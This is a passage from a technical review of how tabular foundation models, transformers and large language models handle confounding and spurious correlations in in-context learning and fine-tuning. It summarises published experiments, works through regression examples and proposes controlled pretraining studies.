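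The difference between Heart and Law fits ordinary Bayesian prediction. Without the planted feature, TabPFN classified 96% of Heart cases correctly, so the feature could add little. If the original features in Law are weak predictors of who is in the minority class, a good predictor would rely on the planted feature much more than in Heart. Varying the planted feature's reliability within one dataset would test this explanation.

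Schiffman's *Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?*, a 2025 workshop paper, tests robustness without adding a spurious feature to the data. It measures worst-group balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive cases with its accuracy on negative cases in each demographic group, then takes the lower group's average.

| Dataset | TabPFN | CatBoost (decision trees) | Random forest | Logistic regression |
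|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.744 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.746 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.480 | 0.519 | 0.478 | 0.299 |
| German Credit | 0.607 | 0.653 | 0.637 | 0.644 |

TabPFN came last on two datasets and second on the other, so its pretraining gave it no general advantage. On Adult, when both models used separate decision thresholds for each group, the gap in true positive rates between groups was 0.025 for TabPFN and 0.029 for logistic regression. Schiffman also reports that TabPFN's gap was 3.4 times as large as logistic regression's, but that figure compares TabPFN without separate thresholds (0.099) to logistic regression with them.

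These results are only indirect evidence about spurious features. The test rows came from the same data as the context, so any correlation between group and outcome was equally useful in both. A model could also do poorly on one group because its members are harder to classify, without relying on a feature that stops predicting the outcome at test time.

### Pretraining for a different question

A model could learn something else from the same kind of tables if it had different targets. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), Helli, Schnurr and colleagues generate pretraining tables from causal models that shift over time. A relationship in the earlier rows may be weaker or different in the later ones, so training a model to predict later rows from earlier ones encourages it to allow for change. It might not learn to handle a confounder that disappears suddenly, because that is a different kind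 of change.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) goes further and changes the prediction task. Its transformer is similar to TabPFN and also takes an ordinary table as context, where the data may have hidden confounders. But it predicts what would happen if someone set one column, the treatment, to a chosen value.

Robertson and colleagues generate the answers by removing every arrow in the causal graph that points to the treatment, setting the treatment at random and computing the outcome. In the hospital example, assigning scanners at random would break the link between poverty and scanner. A model that treated the original correlation as a causal effect would then have a high loss.

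In tests on more than 1,000 synthetic datasets, Do-PFN performed about as well as methods that knew the true causal graph and better than standard regression models without that knowledge. Even with pretraining, some effects cannot be determined from the data. If a direct effect and a hidden common cause would produce the same table, the model can at best spread its prediction over both possibilities. Robertson and colleagues report that Do-PFN is appropriately uncertain in such cases. Its performance also depends on how well the synthetic causal models represent the real one.

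### Confounding in linear regression

Linear regression shows exactly how the training target matters. Suppose we want to know how years of schooling, $x$, affect wages, $y$. Ability, $u$, increases both but does not appear in the data. Let $z$ be the result of a scholarship lottery that affects how long people study and has no other effect on wages. With all variables measured from their averages,

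$$x=\theta z+u+\omega,\qquad y=\beta x+\phi u+\varepsilon,$$

where $\omega$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent noise. The aim is to estimate $\beta$, the effect of schooling. With enough data, least squares instead gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=\beta+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

The second term is the bias. It attributes part of the effect of ability to schooling, and more data doesn't reduce it.

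The lottery is an instrument, a variable that affects $x$ but is unrelated to the confounder and affects $y$ only through $x$. It removes the bias because

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z,x)}=\frac{\beta\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}=\beta.$$

The usual method, two-stage least squares, first predicts schooling from the lottery and then regresses wages on the predicted schooling. Predicted schooling varies only with the lottery, so ability no longer distorts the estimate. If the lottery has little effect on schooling ($\theta$ is close to zero), the estimate becomes unreliable because the denominator is close to zero.

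Whether a model should remove the bias depends on the query. Suppose $\theta$, $\phi$ and the variances of $z$, $u$, $\omega$ and $\varepsilon$ all equal 1. Least squares then gives $\beta+1/3$. The table shows the mean squared error of predicting $y$ from $x$ with each coefficient.

| Query | True coefficient β | Least-squares coefficient β + 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same confounding as the context | 2.00 | 1.67 |
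| Confounder removed | 1.00 | 1.22 |

Training on confounded queries rewards the biased coefficient. Training on unconfounded queries rewards the true one, much as balanced-query training rewards ignoring the background.

Providing an instrument does not change the incentive. If the query is confounded and includes $z$, a model can use $x-z=u+\omega$ to estimate the confounder and then predict

$$\hat y=\beta x+\tfrac12(x-z),$$

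which lowers the error to 1.50. The model would be using the instrument to exploit the confounder more effectively.

### Training on unconfounded queries

In *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025) trained a transformer to remove this kind of bias. In economics, endogeneity is a correlation between a regressor and the error term, which confounding can cause. A hidden confounder affects the context examples but not the query.

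They first prove that a transformer can carry out two-stage least squares. Let $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ hold the instruments, regressors and outcomes for all the examples. The procedure updates its estimates of both stages together:

$$\Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t-\eta Z^\top(Z\Theta_t-X),$$

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t-\alpha\,\Theta_t^\top Z^\top(Z\Theta_t\beta_t-Y).$$

The first line improves the prediction of the regressors from the instruments, and the second uses that prediction to improve the estimate of $\beta$. With suitable step sizes $\eta$ and $\alpha$, this estimate approaches the two-stage estimate exponentially fast. A block of two attention layers can perform one round of updates, so repeating the block performs the whole procedure.

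This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A second theorem shows that the weights with the lowest possible training loss predict nearly as well as the true coefficients, given enough training sequences, context examples and repeated blocks. Ordinary training could still settle on other weights, so experiments are needed to test what it learns.

In the experiments, each sequence had up to 50 examples with five regressors and ten instruments. Liang and colleagues drew new confounder effects for each sequence, with negative and positive effects equally likely, so a fixed correction stored in the weights would not work. The trained transformer performed about as well as two-stage least squares, and both did better than ordinary least squares.

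The transformer did better than two-stage least squares in three harder cases: when the instruments were weak, when they affected the regressors only through their squares, and when there were only three instruments for five regressors. Liang and colleagues suggest that it learned a more advanced way of handling confounding. It may also have benefited from the fact that all the training coefficients came from the same distribution, which would let it predict typical values when the instruments provided little information. In the squared case, for example, two-stage least squares gets almost no information from the instruments, because a normally distributed instrument is uncorrelated with its own square.

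### Training on confounded queries

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, studied a transformer whose training targets were confounded too. In their model,

$$x_j=r_j\varepsilon+\kappa_j,\qquad y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the hidden confounder, $r_j$ is the strength of its effect on feature $j$, and $\kappa_j$ is independent noise. They train the transformer to predict $y$, but judge it by how well it predicts $w\cdot x$, the part that would remain without the confounder.

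They prove that, for a simplified one-layer transformer, confounded pretraining shifts the weights away from a set that would give unbiased predictions. The shift grows in proportion to the strength of the confounding. One term in their bound on the resulting bias depends on the sum of the $r_j$, so effects of opposite sign can cancel, unlike in least squares.

Their experiments with deeper, nonlinear transformers show the same pattern. In a five-layer model, prediction error rose from 0.280 to 0.600 as the strength of the confounding quadrupled. But the model learned to predict confounded outcomes, and the bias lowers its training loss on that task.

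Wang and colleagues correct a trained model without changing its weights by using a small set of unconfounded examples, which might come from a randomised experiment. They prompt the model with these examples and record its predictions. They then prompt it again with the same inputs, but replace each label with the difference between the true label and the first prediction. The second output estimates the model's error, so they can use it to correct the first.

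A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the model's output is always $a$ times the right answer, whatever the labels are. The first prompt gives $ay$ and the second gives $a(1-a)y$, so the corrected prediction is

$$ay+a(1-a)y=\big(1-(1-a)^2\big)y.$$

If the model overestimates by 20%, the corrected prediction is 4% too low. In the five-layer model, the correction reduced the error from 0.600 to 0.260 under the strongest confounding. The correction also works if the new examples are slightly confounded, but it took 1.3 to 2.6 times as many examples to reach the same error.

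Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a language model that predicted restaurants' popularity and ratings from Yelp reviews. With 60 corrective examples, the average error fell from 23.8 to 16.7 for popularity (on a scale of about 0 to 100) and from 0.46 to 0.16 for ratings. The gain was much smaller with 15 examples, so the improvement may come partly from having more good examples in the context. Giving the uncorrected model the same examples in a single prompt would show how much the second prompt adds.

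The training target is not the only difference that could explain why Liang and colleagues succeeded while Wang and colleagues found bias. Only Liang and colleagues provided instruments. The direction of the confounding also differed, because Wang and colleagues drew the $r_j$ between 0 and 1, so the confounder always pushed in the same direction. A model could store part of that bias in its weights and keep applying it when the context is not confounded.

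A controlled comparison would involve training two copies of a transformer on the same confounded contexts and instruments, but removing the confounder from one copy's queries. If the target determines what the models learn, the copy with unconfounded queries should estimate the true coefficient. The other copy should learn to estimate the confounder from the instrument and rely more on the confounder.

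## Language models shown ambiguous or misleading examples

The text used to train a large language model wasn't collected for an experiment, so researchers can rarely choose which correlations it contains. But they can choose the examples in the prompt. If two features predict the label equally well in those examples, the model's answers to later items where the features predict different labels show which feature it tends to use.

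### Two rules that fit the same examples

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 this way in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Here is a shortened prompt of the kind they used, with invented reviews. The model sees only the first and last columns.

| Review | Sentiment | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving story with a superb cast. | Positive | Film | 1 |
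| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | Negative | Restaurant | 0 |
| I laughed from the first scene to the last. | Positive | Film | 1 |
| Tiny portions at silly prices. | Negative | Restaurant | 0 |
| The best noodles in town. | Positive | Restaurant | ? |

The labels could stand for sentiment or subject. The model's answer for the last review shows which rule it is following, 1 for sentiment or 0 for subject.

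The real prompts had 16 examples, eight for each label, and no description of the task. For each pair of features, Si and colleagues used 1,200 test items on which the two features disagreed. The prompt examples give no reason to prefer either feature, so a consistent preference must come from earlier training. The short Waterbirds-severe contexts were probably ambiguous in the same way.

Of the two models, davinci was a plain language model, while OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model followed the usual feature, meaning the one the dataset's original labels record. In the entailment task, that feature is whether one sentence follows from another.

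| Usual feature | Rival feature | davinci (%) | text-davinci-002 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Entailment | Shared words | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Answer to a yes/no question | Shared words | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Toxicity | Race mentioned | 53.0 | 50.9 |

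Both models almost always used sentiment rather than punctuation or length. On entailment and yes/no questions, davinci tended to use the superficial feature and text-davinci-002 the usual one. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

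A score near 50% is hard to interpret, because a model that can't use either feature will also score about 50%. This seems to have happened with davinci. When Si and colleagues changed half of the examples so that the labels followed entailment and not genre, its use of entailment rose from 11.5% to only 53.4%. It had stopped following genre but apparently couldn't judge entailment from the examples, which may be mostly why it preferred genre originally.

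### How far a prompt can change the preference

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature in four ways:

- **Instruction:** they described the feature at the start of the prompt and asked the model to use it.
- **Label words:** they replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long".
- **Explanations:** they added a sentence to each example, such as one saying that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1.
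- **Separating examples:** they changed eight of the 16 examples so that only the chosen feature matched the label.

The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the rival feature when they steered it in that direction.

| Rival feature (usual feature) | No help | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant (sentiment) | 7.6 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
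| Length (sentiment) | 1.4 | 18.9 | 72.3 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Final punctuation (sentiment) | 0.9 | about 15 | 3.4 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| Genre (entailment) | 34.1 | 75.8 | 96.6 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| Shared words (entailment) | 39.2 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

A model's strong preference for one feature over another can be easy to reverse. The model followed sentiment over subject 92% of the time, but examples that separated the two features reversed this preference almost completely. Separating examples had almost no effect when the choice was between sentiment and punctuation. The model still followed sentiment on 98% of the test items, even though punctuation matched all 16 labels and sentiment matched only eight, no better than chance.

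A learner weighing the two rules against each other would need an extreme bias to stay with sentiment after eight separating examples. If it expects 10% of labels to be wrong, each example multiplies the odds in favour of punctuation by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so its prior odds in favour of sentiment would have to be more than 43 million to 1. More plausibly, the model never treated punctuation as a possible rule, or couldn't extract it reliably. Si and colleagues suspect that some features, such as shared words, are hard for the models to recognise.

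Label words were often more effective than separating examples, although they add no evidence about which feature fits the labels. Si and colleagues think this suggests that in-context learning works partly by recognising a familiar task. Wang, Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 model also seemed to do this. Instruction tuning may strengthen this reliance on familiar tasks. Averaged over the sentiment tests, separating examples raised the use of the rival feature to 53.6% in davinci but only 39.6% in text-davinci-002.

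Both models are now old, and there seem to be no published tests of this design on models released in 2026. The nearest recent work, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), gives models with 30 and 235 billion parameters two, four or eight examples of a relation, such as companies paired with their founders. The models were more accurate when the examples identified the relation than when they were ambiguous, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. The larger model is probably somewhat bigger than GPT-3, so ambiguity still lowers accuracy at that scale. But the experiment measures only whether the answers are right, so it doesn't show which rival relation the models preferred.

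### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Prompting shows a model only a few examples of a spurious correlation, while fine-tuning can show it thousands. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) compares the two approaches on entailment, paraphrase and question-answering tasks. The prompted models were LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and instruction-tuned versions of them. The fine-tuned models were versions of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model.

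Weber and colleagues gave fine-tuned and prompted models examples from a standard dataset with known spurious correlations, then tested them on questions from that dataset and from an adversarial one designed without those correlations. The prompted models performed worse overall but lost proportionally less accuracy on the adversarial questions than the fine-tuned models did. Because the adversarial questions may also be harder for other reasons, a second test used only those questions and varied the source of the examples. Fine-tuned models did much worse when trained on the standard dataset rather than the adversarial one, while the source made little difference for prompted models.

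This result may instead mean that the models barely learned from their examples, and so missed the spurious correlations along with most other information in them. Every prompt also described the task, so a model could answer without using the examples. Weber and colleagues' later experiments fit this interpretation. The choice of examples had small effects on accuracy, and the wording of the final instruction had by far the largest. One would want evidence that informative examples change a prompted model's answers before crediting it with resisting a spurious feature.

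*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) concludes that a few examples in the prompt are not enough to stop language models from using shortcuts. This is less favourable to prompting than Weber and colleagues' result, but the two may be compatible. Weber and colleagues tested whether the examples introduce a shortcut, and a model may have learned other shortcuts in pretraining that a few examples can't remove.

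*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison, using the same model, examples and example order for both methods. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the label was one of two nonsense words, "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line separates the two labels when the pairs are plotted on a grid. The researchers varied the angle of this line and gave Llama 3 8B up to 200 examples of each label.

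Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but made different errors. The prompted model was more biased towards a line at 45°, which is equivalent to judging which number is larger. It overestimated the angle when the true line was at 30° and underestimated it at 60°. Confavreux and colleagues attribute this to stronger biases from pretraining. Qwen and Gemma models showed similar biases, especially with few examples.

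Comparing the two numbers works rather like a spurious feature here. If the true line passes through the centre of the grid at 30°, choosing the label by which number is larger is right for about 89% of all pairs. It fails for pairs between the true line and the diagonal where the numbers are equal, such as (90, 80). This correlation is about as strong as the one in the Waterbirds contexts, though nobody introduced it deliberately.

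Llama also used a simpler shortcut. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, an example's numbers and its position both predicted its label perfectly, so the prompt was ambiguous, like those of Si and colleagues. With all ten sets of examples, Llama continued the alternation and so gave every query the same label, regardless of its numbers. It learned the numerical rule when the examples were in random order. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

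The two methods also affected the model's internal representations differently. By the middle layers, fine-tuning had pushed the representations of the inputs into two opposite clusters, one for each label. Prompting preserved more of the differences between inputs with the same label. A prompted model could therefore ignore a feature in its answers while still representing it, so finding the feature with a linear probe would not show that the model uses it. Confavreux and colleagues did not manipulate the representations, so they can't say whether the differences in representation cause the differences in bias.

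### Fine-tuning on misleading data

Fine-tuning on more spuriously correlated data doesn't always make a model less accurate. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, with two methods that also use incorrect ones. DPO uses pairs of better and worse answers, and KTO uses individual answers marked as good or bad. For four of the nine patterns, the table gives average accuracy in per cent as the pattern's share rises from 10% to 90%.

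| Pattern in the correct training answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain a particular word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document: are all "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

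Accuracy is a poor measure of reliance in several of these tests. A model that learns to put the word "number" in every solution can still get the sum right, so a steady score doesn't mean it ignored the pattern. In the last row, a model that learns to imitate the training answers will decline questions it could have answered, which explains the large drop but has little to do with choosing between two features of the input. Counting how often the planted words appeared in the models' answers would measure reliance more directly.

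### Naming the feature during training

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature even when the correlation stays in the data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave it out when they use the model. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review was tagged with the topics it mentioned, such as food or ambiance.

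The training data was filtered so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and other reviews scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite correlation. One of the six instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

Without an instruction, training on these data made the model rely on ambiance and lowered its test accuracy. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, and even the worst did much better than ordinary training. Instructions about food or shoe size were much less effective, so merely changing the prompt between training and testing does not explain the benefit. Training normally and then telling the model at test time that scores did not depend on the category also helped little.

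Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why this works. Let $r_0$ be the model's reliance on the feature before training, $r_s$ its reliance when the instruction asks for it, and $r^*$ the level of reliance that the training data reward. Without the instruction, reliance after training should then be

$$r_0+k\,(r^*-r_s),$$

where $k$ is how fully the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose that $r_0=10$, $r_s=60$, $r^*=80$ and $k=1$. Ordinary training raises reliance from 10 to 80. With the instruction, reliance starts at 60, so training needs to add only 20 points, and the model ends at 30 once the instruction is gone.

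If this explanation is right, instructions that produce more reliance on the spurious feature before training should protect better. Across the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried, the correlation between reliance and protection was 0.90. But an instruction that also makes the model better at the intended task should leave it less to learn from the data. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, asking for playful replies during training kept the model from becoming more playful, but also from learning the intended empathy.

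When a test prompt included an instruction to use ambiance, models trained with inoculation relied on it more than models trained without inoculation. Their use of ambiance had come to depend on the instruction. This is in-weights learning, but it resembles what an in-context learner does when it infers from its examples which feature to ignore.

The instruction also provides information that the data lack. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar training set of 4,038 reviews, in which every positive review mentions ambiance and no negative review does. This set has no minority group, so balanced-query training would be impossible. Inoculation needs no counterexamples, but someone has to know which feature is spurious. Topic tags made ambiance especially easy to identify as the spurious feature, though inoculation also worked when the spurious feature was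 a mention of food and the reviews had no tags.

### One preference, two explanations

When text-davinci-002 follows sentiment and ignores punctuation, it shows a preference that existed before the prompt. For in-context learning, this is a biased initialisation, like DINOv2's preference for birds over backgrounds. But if punctuation correlated with sentiment in some of the pretraining text and was misleading elsewhere, pretraining may have penalised its use and so taught the model to ignore it.

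Both descriptions can be correct, because they begin at different points in time. Only learned disregard would mean that correlated data had taught the model to ignore the feature, and the model's answers to prompts can't establish that the disregard was learned. People often name and discuss the sentiment of a review, so a model gets plenty of practice predicting it, but few texts sort reviews by their final punctuation mark. The model might prefer sentiment for that reason alone, even if punctuation had never correlated with it. Si and colleagues say they can't yet explain how the preferences arise from pretraining.

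There is also some reason to doubt that pretraining would penalise a shortcut. Pretraining resembles ordinary training, since a model predicts each word from earlier words in the same document and can use any correlation that holds throughout that document. The shortcut would be penalised only where the correlation breaks, for instance within a document that quotes several sources.

### Controls for a decisive study

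A decisive study would pretrain identical models on two corpora that differ only in the spurious correlation. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supplies part of the method by planting correlations between family names and personal attributes in synthetic training data. One corpus could contain short biographies in which 90% of the Marlows are engineers and 90% of the Teagues are nurses. The other would contain the same biographies with the surnames shuffled, so that each name and profession appeared as often in one corpus as in the other.

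The researchers would then show both models labelled people whose surname and profession predict the label equally well, followed by a nurse with the surname Marlow. If the model trained on the correlated corpus used surnames less than the other model did, the correlation would have taught it to ignore them to some extent. If it used them more, the correlation would have taught it to rely on them. Equal use would suggest that the preference came from something else, such as how easy each feature is to read.

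A third corpus could keep the correlation in the context but remove it from the items that count towards the loss, much as balanced queries do. Harutyunyan and colleagues' CelebA results suggest that this corpus, and not the first, would teach models to ignore the spurious feature. Each corpus would need several runs, with the same starting weights and data order across corpora. The researchers should test the models before and after identical instruction tuning, because the GPT-3 comparison could not separate the effects of tuning from differences in pretraining. They should also check that the models learn from the prompt at all, for example by giving the labels new meanings.

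Finally, the study should test whether any disregard extends beyond the names in the corpus. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) describes a technique that could help, which treats correlations from pretraining as a hidden confounder and replaces the events in a reasoning problem, such as setting an alarm, with randomly chosen capital letters. Like permutation, this stops the model from relying on a fixed association. If replacing the surnames with letters removed the difference between the matched models, the models would have learned something specific to Marlows and Teagues. If the difference remained, pretraining would have changed how they use surnames in general, and a new spurious feature, such as a person's home town, would show whether the change went further.
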